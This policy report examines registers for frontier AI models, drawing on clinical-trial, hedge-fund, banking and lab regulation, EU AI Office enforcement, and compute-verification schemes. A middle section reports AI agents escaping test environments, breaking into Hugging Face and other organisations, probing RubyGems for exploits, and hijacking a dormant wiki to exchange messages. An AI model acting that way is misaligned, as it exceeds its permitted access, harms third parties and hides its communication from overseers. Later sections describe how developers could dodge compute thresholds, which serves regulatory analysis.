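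The journals could enforce registration without legal power because they controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted, and editors could check a registration number with almost no effort. McKernon and colleagues want AI customers to enforce registration in much the same way, and the trial register is good evidence that this method can get many entries registered quickly. But an AI customer has less reason to check, because a business may depend on one model, while a journal loses little by rejecting one paper.

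The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must also post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The act allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day for continuing violations, ten times New York's daily penalty for an AI developer that fails to file.

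A full register can still contain poor entries. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 published trials from three fields of medicine. Fewer than half (147) had been registered before the trial ended with a clearly stated main outcome. Of these, 31 per cent reported a different main outcome in print from the one on the register. The researchers could judge the effect of the change in 23 of the trials whose outcome had changed, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

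Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, but it let outsiders catch them. Mathieu and colleagues needed only the register and the published papers, both of which anyone can read. If the filings had been confidential, as Hadfield proposes for AI, only officials who thought to compare them with the papers could have found the switches.

### Whether trial results changed

The most striking evidence that registration changes what gets reported comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper covers large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later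 (8 per cent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

Patients in the later trials were also getting better ordinary care, including statins and improved blood-pressure treatment, which left a new drug less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation by showing that the share of trials using a placebo had hardly changed, but they could not separate registration from other changes around 2000, because every trial in the later group was registered. Their dividing year also comes before the journal rule and the 2007 law, so the study does not test either.

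One detail does suggest that registration contributed to the fall in reported successes. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have presented up to 14 of the 25 trials (56 per cent) as successes, almost exactly the earlier rate. This doesn't prove that earlier researchers chose their outcomes this way, but it shows how much difference the choice could make.

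AI developers can also choose which safety tests to report. A developer that runs forty tests and publishes thirty may have left out ten that the model failed. A register could prevent this if developers had to list their planned tests before training ended and then account for every one. Neither New York's disclosure statement nor the EU's notification includes such a list. The medical evidence supports this use of a register more strongly than it supports collecting compute estimates, because there is no later publication to compare those estimates with.

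### Late results and unused fines

Registering a clinical trial is easier than reporting its results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of them, and had posted them at all for 64 per cent. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, probably because they employ people to do the paperwork.

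DeVito and colleagues found no improvement after the middle of 2018. The Food and Drug Administration had not fined anyone, although the law allowed it to demand billions of dollars. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron Pharma, and had still not announced a fine by the end of 2024.

The register gave officials the name of each late sponsor and the date its results were due, and DeVito and colleagues could calculate the failures from public data. This suggests that a missing AI filing may have few consequences unless the office is willing to impose a penalty. The comparison isn't exact, because an office with 10 or 15 registered developers can telephone each of them, while the drug regulator oversees thousands of sponsors.

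### Britain's algorithmic transparency records

Britain has a register in which public bodies are supposed to describe their algorithmic tools. They use a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in November 2021, to explain what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how staff oversee its decisions. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Using the template was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers made it mandatory for central government departments.

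The UK's algorithmic transparency standard was mandatory for government departments under policy rather than statute, and a department that ignored it faced no fine. *The Guardian* reported in late November 2024 that the public collection held nine records, and that no Whitehall department had added one since the standard became mandatory. The government published more records in December. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted 33 in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress.

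Judging these totals requires a separate count of the tools in use. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, provided a rough one in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 public bodies that replied to its 2023 survey, 32 (37 per cent) had already deployed AI. Even if each had only one tool that needed a record, nine records would have covered at most 28 per cent of those tools.

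The number of records more than tripled in about two months, while the law and the penalties stayed the same. Press coverage and a parliamentary inquiry are the most likely reasons for the increase. Departments kept adding records in 2025, but a larger total doesn't show how many tools are missing from the register, because new tools also come into use.

American federal agencies had a similar duty to list their uses of AI. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of those 20 had filed some incomplete or inaccurate data. The agencies had no trade secrets to protect from their own government, so private developers may well do worse if nobody checks their filings.

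### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them that month to request information from AI companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because the requests were reported on 26 August, first in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and then in Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, on requests sent that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn message that Virkkunen posted the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* quotes.

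The requests were of two kinds. One concerned safety and went to developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some leading developers did not receive this request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

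The other kind concerned copyright. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission wrote to companies that had not done so or had not answered its informal questions. Mondaq says the recipients had done neither, but Virkkunen told Euractiv that either failure was enough. On her account, a company could have received a request even after publishing its summary, if it had not answered the informal questions.

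The number of companies is also uncertain. Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 for copyright alone, while Borak and Boursorama give the same figure for safety and copyright together. The combined figure is probably right, because in October Virkkunen put the numbers at about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report.

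The Commission did not name any recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed in an interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported on 9 October.

### How the Office found the companies

The EU has no general register of companies that provide AI models. Providers must notify the Commission only about models with systemic risk, and many of the companies with missing summaries presumably had no such model. The Commission has not explained how it found these companies, but it could have done much of the work by searching the web.

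Training-data summaries are public documents, so outsiders can see when one is missing. By March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had reviewed five summaries, four of which passed, and had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). These outside researchers could identify the gaps because the companies are widely known to make AI models.

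The AI Office also had other ways to learn about providers. It had held informal talks with them for months, and some companies had signed its voluntary code of practice. Companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Mätzler explains that the Office had also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Anyone who uses a model from an obscure provider can therefore alert the Office to it.

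All of these methods work best for companies that someone already knows about. A small provider with few European customers and no summary could go unnoticed for years. A general register would help most with companies that are willing to comply but unknown to officials, since a company that ignores one publication duty may ignore a registration duty too. The register would also show officials when each model went on the market. They need that date before they can call a missing summary a breach, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

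The notifications do seem to have been useful for the safety questions, because the Office had to know which companies had models with systemic risk before it could ask about their extra duties. Only about ten companies were involved, so officials could have compiled a similar list from the news, but a notification settles whether a particular company belongs on it.

### Staff and legal force

According to Mätzler, the letters are titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to answer. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. It can also fine companies for false or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

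Using that last set of powers requires staff who can test models. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan's figure for the unit that evaluates advanced models is slightly lower, at 36. Politico published the same number, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. The figures may differ because they were taken at different dates or cover different jobs.

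*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people. That would more than double a unit of 36 if they all joined it, but some will probably work elsewhere in the Office.

Even the smaller figure gives three or four people for each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions. That should be enough to read the answers closely and reply, but it may not be enough to test the models. Virkkunen says that evaluating them is getting harder and takes great expertise and enough time (TVN24). The Commission sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work, so it appears to be relying partly on evaluators to whom the developers grant access.

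It is too early to judge what the Commission will do with the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German technology article, reports that the Commission had only asked for information and had not established a breach. Citing Euronews, it adds that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures about the summer's hacking incidents insufficient.

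### What the Commission knew about the incidents

Those incidents are a harder test of what the authorities know. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company could reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions but did not know which model had carried them out, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its models were responsible and had escaped from a test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was unreleased.

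Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed two days later that OpenAI had sent a notification. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials said the next day that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. For OpenAI, this presumably means before its own announcement, because Hugging Face had already published news of the attack.

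For at least part of those five days, then, the victim did not know whose model had attacked it. It could not have found out from any register of models now established by law. The EU's notices contain an estimate of training compute, which no one can work out from an attacker's logs. A register of agents, as Hadfield and Blycha and colleagues propose, would be more relevant if every agent carried an identifier that others could read. But this agent had broken out of a test environment and might not have presented one.

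The trade body European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained soon afterwards that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. Most of what the Commission knew also came from OpenAI, which chose to send the information when the victim had already gone public and the story was likely to come out.

In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, the software registry. Independent security researchers made this public on 11 September and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received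 no formal report.

In the other, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports, citing Reuters, that Regnier confirmed a filing but would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI may have filed late, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The takeover happened in the spring, and without the filing date outsiders cannot tell whether the Office first learned of it from OpenAI or from the press.

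Part of the trouble is that the AI Act is unclear about how bad an incident has to be before it must be reported, as Euractiv notes. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the law as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx reports that some experts think the Act does not cover these incidents at all, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption matters less for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe.

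Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude from the Hugging Face case that developers need stronger duties to share information. The European incidents support this conclusion, because a company that judges an incident minor can keep it to itself until somebody else finds it, and registration would not change that.

### Checking a declared training run

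Verifying what a developer says about its training runs is a separate problem, and outsiders have less evidence to work with. According to the study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, officials need both to check the figures that developers declare and to make sure that no large run goes undeclared.

For declared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate of compute based on parameters and tokens with the one based on hardware. Suppose a developer reports 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The first method gives:

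C ≈ 6 × (300 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the European threshold. The developer's hardware records show 16,000 chips running for 40 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak, which is ordinary for a large run, the second method gives about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. The two figures would agree only if the chips had run at about 16 per cent of their peak.

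There may be an innocent explanation, such as a faulty cluster that sat idle for days. The developer may also have left out the compute for reinforcement learning, which the first formula does not count. In either case, officials would know what to ask about. They would have to request most of these numbers, because neither New York's form nor the EU's basic notification includes them.

A dishonest developer can defeat the comparison by making both sets of numbers agree, so officials need a record the developer does not control. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company's bills would show how many it used and for how long, without revealing anything about the model's design. A developer with its own data centre has no such bills, but officials could at least check its electricity use to see whether a cluster it described as idle was running.

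### Finding an undeclared one

The most detailed scheme for finding hidden runs comes from Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard University, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind. Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to break agreed rules on training, without having to see every developer's secrets. The scheme works as follows:

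1. Governments keep track of who owns specialised AI chips, starting from the few factories that make them, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.
2. From time to time, software built into each chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from the weights. A change to any weight changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights.
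3. For each run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals along the way.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their fingerprints. For each one, the developer must produce a transcript of the run that created those weights.
5. The inspectors repeat some randomly chosen stretches of the training. They start from one saved copy of the weights and check that they arrive very close to the next.

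A fingerprint that matches no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. If inspectors find that the training described in a transcript would not produce the weights, they have evidence of a false declaration. Once they trust a transcript, they can use it to calculate how much compute the run used.

Inspectors can detect a secret training run without examining every chip. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, a secret run uses 10,000 of them, and each chip in the run has recorded at least one fingerprint. If inspectors examine 30 chips at random, the chance that at least one comes from the secret run is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent.

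A large training run takes longer on a small number of chips, which gives inspectors more chances to find it. Running at half speed, 1,000 of the chips in the Commission's worked example would need about 234 days to perform 10^25 operations. Inspectors who checked 100 chips a month would make seven inspections in that time. If each chip they checked had a 1% chance of exposing the run, the chance that every inspection missed it would be about 0.99^700, or less than one in a thousand.

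### How feasible the scheme is

Several parts of Shavit's scheme did not exist when he proposed it. Chips would need software that records the fingerprints and that their owners cannot secretly alter, even with physical access to the chips. Large models are also spread over many chips, so each fingerprint covers only a fragment of the weights, and inspectors need to know which fragment. Governments would have to account for chips sold before tracking began.

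Repeating the training is also an imperfect check, because chips may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. The tiny rounding differences build up, so two honest runs from the same starting point don't end with identical weights. Inspectors must allow for some difference, and a cheat can try to hide inside that allowance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One of their checks uses the fact that a model tends to remember data it has just seen better than data it has not. If the transcript lists certain text as training data used between two saved copies of a model, the later copy should be noticeably better at predicting that text. In tests on language models far smaller than those the AI laws cover, their methods caught every previously published attack on this kind of proof.

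Secrecy is another obstacle, because the transcript contains the training data and saved weights, which developers most want to protect. Shavit proposes that inspectors check the transcript on computers both sides trust and release only the result. This would be easier to set up between a government and its own companies than between rival countries, which would each suspect the other of tampering with the computers.

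In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are hopeful about verification in the long run. They describe six largely independent methods, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Some use security features inside the chips, some use monitoring devices attached to them, and some rely on people, such as whistleblowers and staff interviewed by inspectors. The researchers caution that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have never faced a determined attacker.

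Erben and colleagues list more modest measures. Besides comparing the two estimates of compute, they suggest monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Monitoring clusters would need something like the cluster reports that the American rule would have required, and the EU has no equivalent duty. Whistleblower protection is partly in place, since the Commission has launched a whistleblower tool and can interview a company's staff during an investigation, as McNeil notes.

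For the next few years, officials are probably most likely to learn of a hidden training run from a whistleblower. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and dozens of engineers, suppliers and managers will know about it. But most of them will not know whether the developer has notified the authorities. In Europe, they could check once the Commission publishes its list of models, as the AI Act requires.

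## How firms and laboratories behave near a registration line

Hiding a training run breaks the law, but a developer can sometimes avoid registration lawfully by training a smaller model or choosing where to sell it. Researchers have studied how hedge funds, banks, French employers and American biology laboratories responded to comparable rules. Many complied, but others stayed small, changed their terms to fit an exemption, or cut back just long enough to report a lower figure. None of these cases involves an AI developer, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

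### Hedge funds and the two-year lock-up

Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Before 2004, most American managers of these funds did not register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator. The law exempted advisers with few clients and counted a whole fund as one client. In October 2004 the SEC voted to change how it counted clients and gave managers until 1 February 2006 to register, according to *SEC Approves New Rule Requiring the Registration of Investment Advisers* (2004), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

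To register, a manager had to complete a 35-page form about its owners, conflicts of interest and past legal trouble. The rule did not apply to managers with less than $25 million, or to funds that barred investors from withdrawing their money for at least two years (a "lock-up").

The SEC intended the lock-up exemption for private equity and venture capital, which normally tie up money for years. To qualify, a fund had to keep each new investor contribution for two years. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2004) notes exceptions, such as the death of the investor or the loss of key staff at the manager. ThinkAdvisor's *Roye Says Extended Lock-Ups May Raise Red Flags* (2005) reports that Paul Roye, a senior SEC official, expected few hedge fund investors to accept a lock-up this long.

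SEC commissioner Paul Atkins feared that the exemption would hurt the investors the rule was meant to protect. He warned that if managers lengthened their lock-ups, investors would have "less freedom to vote with their feet" when a fund did badly (ThinkAdvisor's *Tremont Studying Products with Longer Lock-Ups* (2005)).

Some managers did lengthen their lock-ups. The Wall Street Journal (2005) reported that Atticus, which managed over $7 billion, planned a two-year lock-up or some other exempt arrangement for any new money it accepted. An academic told the newspaper that more firms were asking for two-year lock-ups, probably because of the SEC. The Crossing Wall Street blog post *A Loophole for Hedge Funds* names SAC and Kingdon as two more firms that were lengthening theirs. It adds that Lone Pine did not need to register because it was closed to new investors. Managers may have had another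 motive besides the rule, since they also benefit from holding clients' money for longer.

But few funds seem to have used the exemption. Meland (2006), in *Lock-Up*, reported just after the deadline that managers had used it much less than expected, and Compliance Week's *Funds Decide to Endure Registration Rule* gave a similar account. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (2008), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk*, provide a rough count. They compared the SEC filings with a commercial database of 4,019 active funds and found filings for the managers of 2,299. Of the other 1,720 funds, 73 per cent belonged to foreign companies with few American investors and 22 per cent were too small. Only 2 per cent, or about 34 funds, had lock-ups longer than two years. The count doesn't show how much money those funds held, or how many had changed their terms because of the rule.

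Roye's prediction therefore seems to have been largely right. Managers could use the exemption only if their customers gave something up, and most managers either could not get customers to agree or did not think it worth asking.

A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 23 June 2006, less than five months after the deadline. The court objected to the SEC's decision to count a fund's investors as the manager's clients. Even a rule this short-lived can leave changes behind, because managers who had lengthened their lock-ups did not have to shorten them again. A lawyer for several hedge funds said his clients were "not going to give it up", according to Institutional Investor's *Will Lock-Up Loophole Haunt HFs*.

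### What the hedge fund filings revealed

Brown and colleagues used the filings to test whether the SEC's form provided any new information. Of the 879 management companies they matched, 126 (14.3 per cent) reported a past legal or regulatory problem, ranging from a civil suit to a felony. The share among all registered investment advisers was similar, at 14.8 per cent. Problems often went together with conflicts of interest. For example, 73 per cent of funds with a problem had a related firm that traded securities, compared with 24 per cent of other funds.

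Lenders seem to have known about these risks already. Before the filings, funds with problems had borrowed less on average, and their management companies were more likely to have a single majority owner, which suggests that potential partners had stayed away. Ordinary investors, however, put about as much money into funds that performed well whether the estimated risk of fraud or mismanagement was high or low. They may not have known about the risk, or they may not have cared.

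The same division could exist in AI. A cloud company that rents out the chips, or an investor with a seat on the board, probably knows more about a developer's training runs than New York or the EU asks developers to report. A register would be most useful to officials and small customers, who lack that access.

Amaranth Advisors, a large hedge fund company, does not appear to have filed before it collapsed in September 2006, even though it was not exempt. Brown and colleagues say this should have been highly informative. It fits the argument by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly that avoiding a light duty is a warning sign, but it is only one case, and Amaranth's investors were not protected.

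Hedge fund managers who complied may also have behaved better. Honigsberg studied several changes in the law between 2004 and 2010 and found that regulation reduced the misreporting of financial results, and that disclosure requirements drove the improvement (Columbia Business School's *Hedge Funds Clean Their Act*). She later wrote in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure Rules on Hedge Fund Governance* (2019) that the rules led funds to change their governance, which in turn reduced misreporting. This is some of the best evidence that a register can improve conduct even if it cannot be used to refuse anyone, although hedge funds also became subject to SEC enforcement when they registered.

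### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required banks whose failure would damage the world economy to hold extra capital to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on features such as size, complexity and links with other banks. Fixed thresholds divide the scores into bands, and a bank in a higher band must hold more capital. Banks traditionally reported the underlying figures as of a single day at the end of the financial year.

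Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017. In the last quarter, scores fell by an average of 0.3 points at banks outside the scoring exercise, which served as the comparison group. The fall was 3.1 points larger for banks that had to report, and a further 8.2 points larger for the eight officially classed as globally important, for a total of 11.6 points. Most bands in the scoring system are 100 points wide.

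Two details suggest that the banks were responding to the rule. Reporting banks close to a threshold cut their scores by about 8 points more than other reporting banks. The cuts were also larger at banks with more "repos", which are very short-term loans secured by assets such as bonds. A bank can let these expire in late December and start new ones in January.

Stronger evidence comes from *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), which uses data from 2010 to 2022 to compare the behaviour of 70 of the world's largest banks before and after the extra capital requirement began in 2016. Banks just below a threshold had behaved much like the others before the requirement, but afterwards they made larger year-end cuts in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Naylor and colleagues attribute to the rule cuts of about €30 trillion in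 the contracts' face value, or between 3 and 5 per cent of the world total.

The industry bodies GFMA, IIF and ISDA deny that there is robust evidence of such behaviour. The comparison with the years before 2016 is good evidence against their claim in the case of derivatives. Naylor and colleagues are more cautious about repos, where their results depend more on each bank's type of business.

The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures. Regulation Tomorrow's legal blog post *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024) explains that the committee saw benefits in averaging daily values. Suppose a bank scores 235 all year, the threshold is 230, and the bank cuts its score by 12 points for the last five days. Using the year-end figure, it scores 223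 and drops into the lower band. Using a daily average, it would score about 234.8 and stay in its band. It would have to keep up the cut for more than 152 days to bring the average below 230.

An AI developer can't temporarily shrink a finished training run, because the total computation it used can't fall. A register of computing clusters would be easier to manipulate if it were based on how many chips a company was renting on a fixed date, because the company could rent fewer that day.

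### French firms with 49 employees

Some firms stay below a threshold for years. When a French firm reaches 50 employees, many labour laws start to apply, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the whole population of French firms between 1995 and 2007. They found bunching, an unusual number of firms just below the size at which a duty begins.

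"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" uses the number of firms clustered just below 50 employees to estimate the cost of labour laws that apply from 50. Employers behaved as if reaching 50 employees brought a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. In the paper's main case, the laws cost France 3.4 per cent of its national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most and small firms gained. The clustering is visible in the data, but the estimate of the national cost depends on an economic model and its assumptions about wages. The head counts also came from tax records, so some firms may have reported 49 employees while employing more.

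These French duties are much heavier than filling in New York's form, and they grow with the workforce. The study is therefore a better guide to what could happen if registered developers also had to pay for audits and extensive testing than to the effects of registration alone.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens. A 2002 law required laboratories holding any listed pathogen to register with the government, and their staff had to pass security checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined whether research had been damaged.

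They counted scientific papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the change, and traced which authors had written together. For comparison, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that was not on the list. If authors had begun leaving research on the listed pathogens and on *Klebsiella* faster, the cause would probably have been something affecting biology in general.

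After 2002, more scientists published more papers, new authors entered the field, and more institutions worked together. But authors also came and went faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The most striking change was that each paper cost two to five times as much research money.

The rules may explain part of this, since guards, records and security checks all cost money. But the government also greatly increased its spending on biological defence at the same time. Some of that money probably went on secure buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and even successful grants take years to lead to publications. *Klebsiella* research did not get a similar increase, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding.

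The study is still a reason not to judge an AI register by the number of models developers release, since that number could keep rising while each model became more expensive to produce. But the pathogen rules required physical security as well as registration, so a short form about a company's owners and contacts should cost far less.

### Distilling a large model

An AI developer near a threshold has more ways to adjust than a laboratory that holds anthrax. One is to distil a large model into a smaller one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a clause that directly addressed distillation. Governor Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, when she and the legislature had reportedly already agreed to amend it, according to Mondaq. The final version has no such clause.

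| | Text signed in December 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | More than 10^26 operations, with compute worth over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Included if made from such a large model, with compute worth over $5 million | No separate rule |
| What counts | For the cost tests, only the final training run | The original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
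| Who has the fullest duties | A company that has spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models in total | A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates |

The $5 million threshold for distilled models was low. Erben and colleagues cite a price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations. At that price, $5 million would buy roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7 per cent of the threshold for large models. The act used published cloud prices, which may be higher, so $5 million could have bought even less.

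The December text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) still left gaps. It covered a distilled model only if the large model it was distilled from had itself passed the 10^26 test, so a model distilled from another distilled model could escape. A company also had no duties until it had spent over $100 million in total. One that spent $6 million on distilling a competitor's model would have needed to do this 17 times to pass that threshold. The distillation clause therefore mainly affected companies that had already trained large models of their own.

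Those companies cannot leave the final register by distilling, because they have still trained a frontier model, though they may avoid a transparency report on the smaller model, as an earlier section explained. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the New York and California laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers, so California probably has the same gap.

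Customers are unlikely to limit this method as they limited the hedge fund lock-ups, because distilled models are usually cheaper and faster to run. Developers already make them for that reason. Restoring the clause would close some of the gap, though officials would have to decide when a small model's abilities are "similar or equivalent" to a large one's.

### Shortening, splitting or understating a run

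A developer could also plan a smaller run. Going from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 cuts only a tenth of the compute and would probably make little difference to the model. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 would have to cut four fifths. Thresholds should therefore most influence developers who expect to finish just above them, like the banks whose scores were close to the edge of a band.

Under New York's final law, changing plans late is less useful because the planned total counts as soon as training starts. Fine-tuning also counts, so a developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would have almost no room to improve the model later.

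Splitting the work between companies may be more effective, because the test is how much compute each developer has used or intends to use. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25. The model has now passed the threshold, but neither company used enough compute to pass it alone. The New York State Senate text treats a group "acting in concert" as one person, which should include partners who planned this together, but whether it includes a company that simply downloaded the model is less clear. The EU deals with this case through its one-third rule for modified models.

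A single developer could instead train three specialised models with 5 × 10^25 operations each and send each question to the most suitable one. Customers would see one product, while each model stayed at half the threshold. The developer would lose some of the benefit of training one model on everything, so this would make most sense if it already wanted specialised models.

Understating the total training compute takes less engineering. With the European Commission's 30 per cent tolerance, a developer could report a true figure of 1.4 × 10^25 floating-point operations as 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The Commission asks developers for their best judgement, and deliberately choosing the lower figure would not meet that standard, but officials would need the developer's records to show that the choice was deliberate.

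Outsiders would struggle to tell when a developer had shortened a run for legal reasons, because a tight budget, a shortage of chips or disappointing early results could have the same effect. Garicano and colleagues could see bunching because France has a huge number of small firms, whereas the US Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to pass its AI thresholds. Better evidence would come from internal messages, or from a notice filed before training that listed much more compute than the developer finally used.

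### Moving compute to inference

The thresholds count training, so a developer can train less and let the model do more work on each answer. Suppose it cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25, which saves 3 × 10^25. The model has 400 billion active parameters and uses about two operations per parameter for each token. The saving would pay for:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (2 × 400 × 10^9) ≈ 3.8 × 10^13 tokens

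If an answer takes 1,000 tokens and the model makes ten attempts instead of one, each answer needs 9,000 extra tokens. The saved compute would cover the extra tokens for about 4.2 billion answers. That would last more than eleven years for a specialised service with a million questions a day, but only six weeks for a popular chatbot with 100 million.

This method therefore suits developers who sell a few valuable answers, such as solutions to programming or scientific problems, more than those who serve the general public. Developers already have good commercial reasons to use more compute for inference, so an increase near a threshold would be weak evidence that they were avoiding the law.

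### Staying below the revenue line

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's note, explains that the amended act replaced a compute-spending test with a revenue test. A developer could now try to avoid the extra duties by keeping its yearly revenue at or below $500 million. Suppose those duties cost $3 million a year and the developer keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. Giving up $15 million of sales would also cost it $3 million, so limiting sales makes sense only if it expects revenue between $500 million and $515 million.

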